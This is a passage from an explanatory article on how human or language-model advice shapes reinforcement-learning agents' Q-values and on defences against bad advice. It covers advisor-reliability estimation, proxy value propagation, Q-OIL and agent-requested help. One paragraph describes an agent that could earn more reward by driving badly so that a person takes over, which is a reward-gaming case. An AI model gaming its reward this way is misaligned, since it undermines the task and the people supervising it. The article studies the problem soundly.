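| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated advisor because they could accept several winning strategies. The simulated advisor had only one strategy and labelled moves that belonged to others as bad. An expert who insists on one method can therefore be a worse advisor than an amateur who recognises any good move.

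The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved the agent's scores, even when the labels came from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". But telling people that silence meant "good" made their labels less useful, perhaps because they then left out approvals that would have helped.

Treating silence as approval may have helped simply because it steered the agent towards moves from fairly good games, so the improvement doesn't show that silence usually means approval. The recorded moves were better than random ones, and labelling all of them "good" worked better than labelling all of them "bad".

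The "keep current" option on the bag-shaking panel is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the advisor likes the present movement or doesn't know what to change. The program multiplies the Q-values by 1 in both cases, which is safe, but a separate "don't know" option would distinguish the two.

### Defences against bad advice

A designer has several ways to limit the damage:

| Defence | What it helps with | Main weakness |
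|---|---|---|
| Fading weight | Any error, once the weight is low | Good advice fades too |
| Cap on requests | Endless repetition of bad advice | Counts requests, not harm |
| Continued exploration | Errors that rewards can reveal | Slow, and risky on a physical robot |
| Estimated reliability | Frequent slips and false beliefs | Depends on what the agent has learned |
| Undo | Slips that the advisor notices | Doesn't correct false beliefs |

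How quickly the advice should fade depends on the task. Griffith and colleagues tuned action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping for a small Frogger board, then tried the same settings on a larger one with 33,360 states. The advice faded before the agent had learned enough, and all three methods did about as well as an agent without advice. Advise still helped, because C depends on the advisor, not on the size of the task.

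Exploration is safer when someone is there to stop the robot. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz had a robot try new actions while a person was watching and keep to approved actions when alone. In a simulated task of pushing a cup across a table, this raised the total reward over training by 44% compared with ordinary policy shaping. The trial with a real robot used data from only ten people and found no significant difference. Under this rule, if a person approves an action by mistake, the robot will repeat it while nobody is there to correct it.

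Advice can also guide exploration without being treated as proof that an action is good. In Q-OIL, the agent adds a bonus to the value of each human correction, which makes it more likely to try similar actions. It keeps a second set of estimates based only on the task's reward and uses these to value future states, so the bonus can't raise the estimated value of the mistakes that led to the correction. The bonus loses influence as corrections become rarer.

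Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with other methods using simulated advisors of different quality. Most methods learned well from perfect advisors. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest advisors, who completed the three tasks only 42%, 44% and 58% of the time. It still learned less well from poor advisors than from good ones.

### Estimating how reliable an advisor is

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise so that the agent estimates C while it learns. It compares the advisor's labels with its own view of which actions are best. Let p be the agent's current probability that an action is right. The estimate of C for that action is

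C = [p × ("right" labels) + (1 − p) × ("wrong" labels)] / (all labels)

Suppose the vertical-shaking advisor has approved Z eight times and disapproved of it twice, while the agent gives Z a 10% chance of being right. The first estimate of how often the advisor is correct is (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2)/10 = 0.26. Because this is below 0.5, further approvals of Z count against Z. The program repeats the calculation with the new estimate, then averages the results over the states and actions the agent encounters.

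In a Pac-Man test with eight simulated advisors whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, every estimate of C converged to the true value. An advisor with C = 0.2 was as useful as one with C = 0.8 once the agent reversed its labels. When the program assumed C = 0.8 for every advisor, the less reliable ones did severe harm.

This is the only defence in the table that could turn a persistent false belief into useful information. But the agent must learn from its own experience that Z is poor, so it still needs to explore. If its early estimates are wrong, it may distrust a good advisor. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this risk by giving less weight to comparisons made while the Q-values are still close to zero.

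A single average can also hide local errors. If an advisor is right in nine states out of ten and always wrong in the tenth, C is about 0.9, and the agent will trust the advisor as much in the tenth state as in the others. Yamagata and colleagues suggested estimating C separately for groups of states but did not test this. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz based another method, REPaIR, on the idea that feedback quality can depend on the state and action, for instance where a person gets confused.

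Recent work on physical robots estimates reliability from how much people's actions vary. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that operators acted consistently when picking up a decorative knot but inconsistently when the task required precision. Their robot stays close to the human's actions where they are consistent and relies more on its own values elsewhere. It reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time taken by a leading method that doesn't make this distinction. *BEE* (2026) also lets reliability differ between dimensions of a single movement, so the robot can follow a person's height adjustment more closely than their sideways one.

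These methods handle inconsistent advice better than advice based on a false belief. An advisor who wrongly believes in vertical shaking may recommend it every time, and a program that measures only variation would give that advice full weight.

### Undoing a command

Undoing mistaken advice is the simplest remedy, but an undo function is hard to build when advice changes the stored Q-values. Suppose the advisor mistakenly doubles Z from its true value of 3.5 to 7 and notices after 42 updates, when the value has fallen to 5. Halving it would give 2.5, which is too low. Restoring an old copy of the Q-table would bring back 3.5 but erase everything else the robot had learned since.

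A better method is to record the 3.5 points that the command added and multiply this record by 1 − α whenever the agent updates the entry. After 42 updates, 1.5 points remain, and subtracting them from the entry gives the correct value of 3.5. This is exact only if the target is fixed, because bootstrapping may already have carried part of the mistake into other entries. With action biasing, the program can undo the advice by resetting the multiplier to 1.

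Griffith and colleagues describe a different kind of undo that Thomaz and Breazeal tried. After negative feedback, the agent updated its values and then returned to its previous state. This reverses the agent's action, not the advisor's command, and a physical robot can't always do it. For example, returning the arm to the centre after a bad swing won't loosen a knot that the swing has pulled tight.

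## Does the idea carry over to agents that use neural networks?

When a neural network replaces the Q-table, human advice can still change the agent's Q-values, but usually through training rather than by direct editing. The program turns the person's input into examples, such as "this action should have a high value in this state", and trains the network to fit them. In most recent systems, the person gives input by taking over the controls and showing the agent what to do.

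### What changes without a table

A value network computes Q-values from a description of the state, such as a camera image, using many adjustable numbers called weights. It can handle far more states than a table could list, but no single weight holds the value of one action in one state.

If the agent has only a few actions, the network can have one output for each, which a designer can still scale. Doubling all the numbers that feed directly into the "sideways" output doubles the value of sideways swings in every state. However, the bag-shaking panel has separate controls for moves from the centre and swings from the outer points, and the network has no separate part for either group.

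In a neural network, changing one Q-value also changes others that share its weights. Suppose a tiny network estimates the value of a long move by adding a weight for "long", which is 2, to a weight for the axis, which is 1 for Y and 3 for Z. A long move then has a value of 3 along Y and 5 along Z. An advisor wants to double the Y move's value to 6. Training on this single example raises both of the move's weights equally, "long" to 3.5 and Y to 2.5. The Y move now has a value of 6, but the Z move has risen to 6.5 and is still the greedy action.

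Stored experience can also undo an edit. Deep Q-learning agents usually keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Old records of an action therefore start pulling its doubled Q-value back down at once, perhaps before the agent has tried the action again, whereas a doubled value in a table stays doubled until the agent updates that entry. An agent that stores 1,000 steps and trains on 128 of them after every action returns to each one about once every eight actions. But replay can also repair a mistaken decrease, even if the agent no longer tries the action.

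Continuous actions cause a different problem. A simulated car's steering and acceleration can each take any value from −1 to 1, so a designer can't list the actions in groups. Agents for such tasks often have two networks, a critic that estimates the Q-value of any action in any state and an actor that learns to output actions with high estimated Q-values. Advice that changes the critic affects behaviour only once the actor has learned from the change.

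A designer could still use multipliers for action biasing. The program would take several candidate actions from the actor, multiply the critic's estimate for each by the multiplier for its group, and carry out the action with the highest result. This requires a rule for which directions count as "sideways", but it doesn't change the network weights. None of the methods below works this way.

### Advice as data and advice as a target

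One simple option is to put advised actions into the replay buffer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot arm sorted objects by colour and shape using camera images. Each agent filled its buffer with 1,000 steps before training. Unadvised agents chose every action at random, while advised agents chose 900 at random and followed a trainer for the last 100. The trainer was either a person or an agent that had already learned the task. With both kinds of trainer, the advised agents finished the task earlier and made fewer mistakes.

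In this method, the trainer's advice changes which actions the agent takes, and therefore the data the network learns from, but it does not directly change the network's Q-values. The network still learns from the task's reward, so the advice does not alter which policy is best.

A more direct option is to give the network target Q-values. To imitate the command "significantly increase sideways shaking", a program could sample many states, record the current Q-values, and train the network towards twice the recorded value for sideways swings. It would also need to train the Q-values of the other actions towards their recorded values, to prevent side effects like the one in the two-weight example. The best-known method of this type uses fixed targets instead of multiples of the current Q-values.

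### Proxy value propagation

Proxy value propagation (PVP), first published in 2023, trains an agent from human takeovers without any task reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, tested it mainly on simulated driving. It works as follows:

1. The agent drives while a person watches. The program stores these steps in a first buffer.
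2. When the person disagrees with the agent, they press a button and take over. The car carries out the human's action, a_h, but the program also records the agent's rejected action, a_n. These steps go into a second buffer.
3. The program trains the value network towards +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one.
4. Bootstrapping spreads these values to steps that have no human input.
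5. The agent learns to choose the actions with the highest values.

For a takeover in state s, the loss that training tries to reduce is

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

For every stored step, with or without a takeover, the program adds the usual bootstrapping error with the reward left out:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

Suppose the car is approaching a traffic cone. The network gives a value of 0.4 to driving straight on and 0.2 to steering left. The agent chooses to drive straight on, and the person takes over and steers left. The takeover loss is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.4 + 1)² = 2.60, where the target is 1 for steering left and −1 for driving straight on. If one update moves each value a tenth of the way to its target, the value of steering left rises to 0.28 and that of driving straight on falls to 0.26, so the agent now prefers to steer left.

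After more training, steering left has a value close to 1. The person did not intervene in the step before, so that step has no label. Its target is γ times the highest value in the next state, or about 0.99 if γ = 0.99. The step before that gets a target of about 0.98, and so on.

This example also shows that the formula doesn't distinguish a good approach from a near-accident. The unlabelled step may have been the mistake that brought the car too close to the cone, yet it receives a high value because a good rescue followed. The person can correct this by taking over earlier next time.

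Giving the agent rewards instead, +1 for the human's actions and −1 for the actions the human rejected, does not work. To learn from a reward, the agent has to know which state followed the action, and the car never carried out the rejected action. That leaves only the +1 rewards, so the agent can get more reward by driving badly and making the person take over. In a preliminary test by Peng and colleagues, an agent with such rewards learned nothing useful, however much the person intervened.

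### Results with human drivers

The main comparison used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and people took over from the agent by keyboard. The table shows how often each trained agent reached its destination on roads it had not seen in training. Behaviour cloning imitates recorded human driving. HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression imitate human corrections. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that had access to the simulator's reward.

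| Method | Steps under human control | All training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |
| Human-AI copilot optimization | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 82% |

PVP did about as well as SAC with a twenty-fifth of the training steps, and much better than the other methods that used human input. It also crashed about 77 times during training, compared with about 1,740 times for TD3. Without bootstrapping, its success rate fell to 22%, so labelling the takeovers was not enough on its own.

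Training took little human time. In MetaDrive, it took about an hour with a gamepad. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it took 16 minutes, and the person was in control for 1,200 of the 20,000 steps. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly.

The comparison with other human-supervised methods is less certain than the gaps suggest. Peng and colleagues gave a standard deviation wherever they repeated an experiment but gave none for the three takeover-based baselines, so each baseline's result seems to come from a single run. They recruited only five people, all college students, and reported results for the best version of each agent from its training run.

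PVP's forerunner was human-AI copilot optimization (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022). It also let a person take over from a learning driver, but it kept human and agent steps in one buffer and sampled them uniformly. As takeovers became rarer, human steps made up a smaller share of the training data, and the agent could forget what the person had shown it. PVP keeps the two kinds of steps in separate buffers and draws half of each training batch from each. When Peng and colleagues removed this even split in CARLA, another driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 33%.

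The older method also chose its actions partly at random, which made the car jitter. Participants found this tiring and gave the method 2.3 out of 5 for how relaxed they felt, compared with 4.7 for PVP. But a version of the older method without the randomness did even worse in CARLA, so randomness does not explain the whole difference in performance.

### Labels of +1 and −1 compared with multipliers

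A label sets the value an action should reach, while a multiplier changes the value it already has. Labels therefore work on zero and negative values, and repeating one does not make the value grow without limit. However, labels do not distinguish "slightly" from "significantly".

The person doesn't need to know the correct Q-value in either case. PVP can use arbitrary numbers because it has no task reward to compare them with. Labels of +10 and −10 would in principle multiply all the values by ten without changing their order.

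The size of the labels matters when there is a task reward. A successful drive in MetaDrive earned about 350 points in total, so the true Q-values could be far above 1, and the labels might make a good human action look poor. When Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward to PVP, the success rate fell from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive and from 73% to 47% in CARLA. They suggest that the reward may not match what people want, but a mismatch in scale could also explain the drops.

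Labels also affect the agent for longer, because PVP keeps the takeovers in a buffer and continues to train on them. The effect of a single multiplication fades as the agent learns from rewards. PVP has no task reward, so it has no reward-based policy to preserve. It trains the agent to imitate the person and avoid further takeovers. If the person is wrong, no reward can correct the mistake, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human driving damages learning.

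An advisor at the bag-shaking panel only has to name a kind of movement, but someone training a PVP agent has to be able to perform the task.

### Mobile robots trained in 15 minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied the same labels to a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot. They added a term that trains the actor to imitate the human's actions directly. The human changes the robot's actions during a takeover, the data it learns from and, through the labels, its Q-values.

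The robots learned from scratch, without a task reward. One task was to move along a corridor using camera and depth images, without hitting people or obstacles. The other was to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. Each training run had 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and took less than 15 minutes including computing time.

For comparison, the researchers trained a behaviour-cloning agent on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. They tested each skill 20 times:

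| Skill | Behaviour cloning | Value labels plus imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight along the corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following a sharp turn (four-legged robot) | 0% | 100% |

These large improvements show that the method can work with real cameras and a joystick operator, but not how much the value labels contributed. The behaviour cloning agent learned only from demonstrations, while the other agent also received corrections in situations that its own mistakes had created. A robot that simply imitated those corrections would have been a more informative comparison, but Peng and colleagues did not test one on the physical robots.

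### Corrections as ordinary data in robot manipulation

Robots that handle objects often have a task reward, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so their designers can treat human corrections as ordinary experience. HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2025) is a leading system of this kind. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) builds on it and describes the procedure. The operator pauses the policy and moves the arm, and the program stores the resulting states, actions and rewards in two buffers, one for human demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience. The critic trains on equal numbers of samples from both.

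The person changes the robot's actions and the data it learns from, but the program gives the person's actions no special value. A correction gains value only through the reward, when it leads to success. The robot therefore still learns to maximise the task's reward, although the corrections may determine which of several solutions it finds.

Johannsmeier and Narang replaced the usual 3D mouse with an interface that lets the operator push the arm directly. On four insertion and assembly tasks, this reduced the number of interventions by 34–64% when both interfaces used the same motor controller. Final success rates were similar. All the measurements come from one trained operator, and only one task was repeated with different random seeds.

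Q-OIL lies between HIL-SERL and PVP. The person changes actions and data, and the program also adds a bonus to the value of each correction. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained two critics with different targets for a human correction:

optimistic target = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

task target = r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here b is the bonus, and Q_task is the critic that never receives it. The actor learns from the optimistic critic.

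Suppose a correction is really worth 0.6, the bonus b is 0.2 and γ is 0.95. Just before the correction, the robot made a mistake that earned no reward, when a better action was worth 0.7. A single critic would value the correction at 0.8 and the mistake at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the robot would learn to repeat the mistake. Two critics would value the mistake at only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which avoids the weakness in the traffic-cone example. In simulation, the two-critic version stayed reliable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

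On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. The table compares it with a method that combined imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning but had no bonus:

| Task | Test episodes | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
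|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% |

The bonus fades as the robot repeats the corrected action without help. If the buffer contains 5 human and 45 unaided examples of an action in the same state, the average bonus is b/10. But Q-OIL also trains the actor to imitate the corrections, with a fixed weight, so even as the bonus fades, the final policy may not be the one that earns the most reward.

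*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) similarly separates advice from value. Its robot learns to predict when a human operator would take over. It uses these predictions to train the actor but leaves them out of the critic's target, so that the operator's habits do not directly change the value estimates.

### Letting the agent decide when it needs help

In the systems above, a person has to watch the agent and decide when to step in. The bag-shaking robot instead asks for help when its recent success rate is low. Newer methods use learned value estimates to make this decision during an episode.

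*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reverses the labels in PVP. Its method, AIM, trains a separate network towards −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ clearly from them, so a high value means the agent probably needs help. Bootstrapping lets the agent ask for help before it reaches the difficult state. The expert then acts until the agent's proposed actions are close enough to the expert's own.

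The agent uses these values only to decide when to ask for help. The policy imitates the expert and uses no task reward, so the expert changes the agent's actions and data. The next table shows results in MetaDrive when the expert could help each agent for at most 2,000 steps. With Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, the agent asks for help mainly when it is uncertain.

| Method | Who starts the help | Steps under expert control | All training steps | Success rate |
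|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| PVP | Human | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |

AIM almost matched its expert, which succeeded 84% of the time. But its advantage over PVP depends on what counts as effort. Cai and colleagues counted every step for PVP, because someone has to watch all the time, but only the expert's own actions for AIM. If watching takes little effort and taking control is tiring, PVP needed less than a quarter as much work as AIM. If the expert can do something else between requests, Cai and colleagues' way of counting makes more sense.

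Someone who is not watching also can't stop a dangerous action that the agent failed to predict. For a car or a robot near people, this is a strong reason to let the human intervene at any time, even if the agent can also ask for help.

The experts in this experiment were trained neural networks, not people. At the start of training, they stepped in whenever the agent's action differed enough from their own. The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study mostly stepped in when progress had stalled. The robot's actions were about as good at those moments as at others. AIM might therefore be worse at predicting when a human supervisor would want to help.

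Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this explanation by building a simulated supervisor that usually intervenes when progress stalls. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. Simulated supervisors that followed other rules matched the human ranking less closely.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also used stalled progress as the signal. Its program estimates how close the robot is to success as a value V between 0 and 1, and adds up how far recent gains in V fall short of an expected gain. It multiplies this total by 1 − V, so a delay counts for less when the robot is close to success. For example, suppose V should rise by 0.02 per step but has not changed for five steps. Ignoring a discount for older steps, the score is 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.01 if V is 0.9.

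When the score is high enough, a recovery policy takes over instead of the human. It searches a memory of past interventions for a similar difficulty and steers the robot towards a good state that followed. A person can still step in if this fails. Both the recovery policy and the person change the robot's actions and the training data, while the task policy continues to learn from reward through HIL-SERL.

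On five tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate was 88% with UniIntervene and 81% with HIL-SERL alone. With only 20 test episodes per task, this difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human work is more convincing, because the share of steps under human control fell on every task, from an average of 34.3% to 14.6%. Unlike AIM, UniIntervene mainly saves the person from acting, and someone still has to be available to supervise.

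### Language models as advisors

A language model can take the human's place as advisor. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model receives a description of the task and writes code that produces examples, each with a state, an action and a suggested Q-value. The value is positive for helpful actions and zero or negative for unhelpful ones. For a robot that has to open a drawer in front of it, moving the arm backwards would get a low value.

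The program trains the value network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the values suggested by the language model. It also trains the actor to move towards the recommended actions and away from the others. This happens once, early in training, after 5,000 steps of exploration. The agent then learns from the task's reward as usual.

Wu tested the method on 20 simulated tasks with robot arms, drones and other machines. The main measure was how many steps an agent needed to reach 80% of the best performance of any baseline. By this measure, Q-shaping was on average 16.87% better than the best baseline for each task, and 55.39% better than TD3, the algorithm it builds on.

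Part of this gain came from selection. Wu started 20 agents with Q-shaping, dropped the weaker half after another 10,000 steps and averaged the results of the rest. A separate test on four robot-arm tasks shows the effect of each part, in training steps:

| Task | TD3 alone | With shaping | With shaping and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | Failed | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Open a drawer | Failed | 275,000 | 265,000 |
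| Sweep an object into a hole | Failed | 860,000 | 790,000 |
| Close a window | 759,999 | 365,000 | 215,000 |

Most of the improvement on these tasks came from the shaping. The test does not separate the effect of the suggested Q-values from that of training the actor directly, so it can't show whether the values alone would have been enough.

Wu argues that even inaccurate suggestions leave the final policy unchanged, because later learning corrects them. For a Q-table, this is the same argument as for any finite number of changes to the stored values. Wu's proof assumes discrete states and actions, whereas the experiments used neural networks and mostly continuous actions. The proof also concerns the best policy for the experience the agent has collected. If bad advice keeps the agent away from a good action, the agent may never learn from that experience how good the action is.

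The experiments measured how well the agents performed, not whether advised and unadvised agents ended up with the same policy. On four tasks, Q-shaping reached much higher peak performance than two methods in which a language model writes a new reward function. Wu presents this result as evidence that Q-shaping can cope with wrong suggestions, but the comparison did not use deliberately wrong Q-values. In a separate check, GPT-4o gave correct values in all ten attempts at the same request. The results therefore show how much a well-informed language model can help, but provide little evidence about how quickly a network recovers from bad advice.
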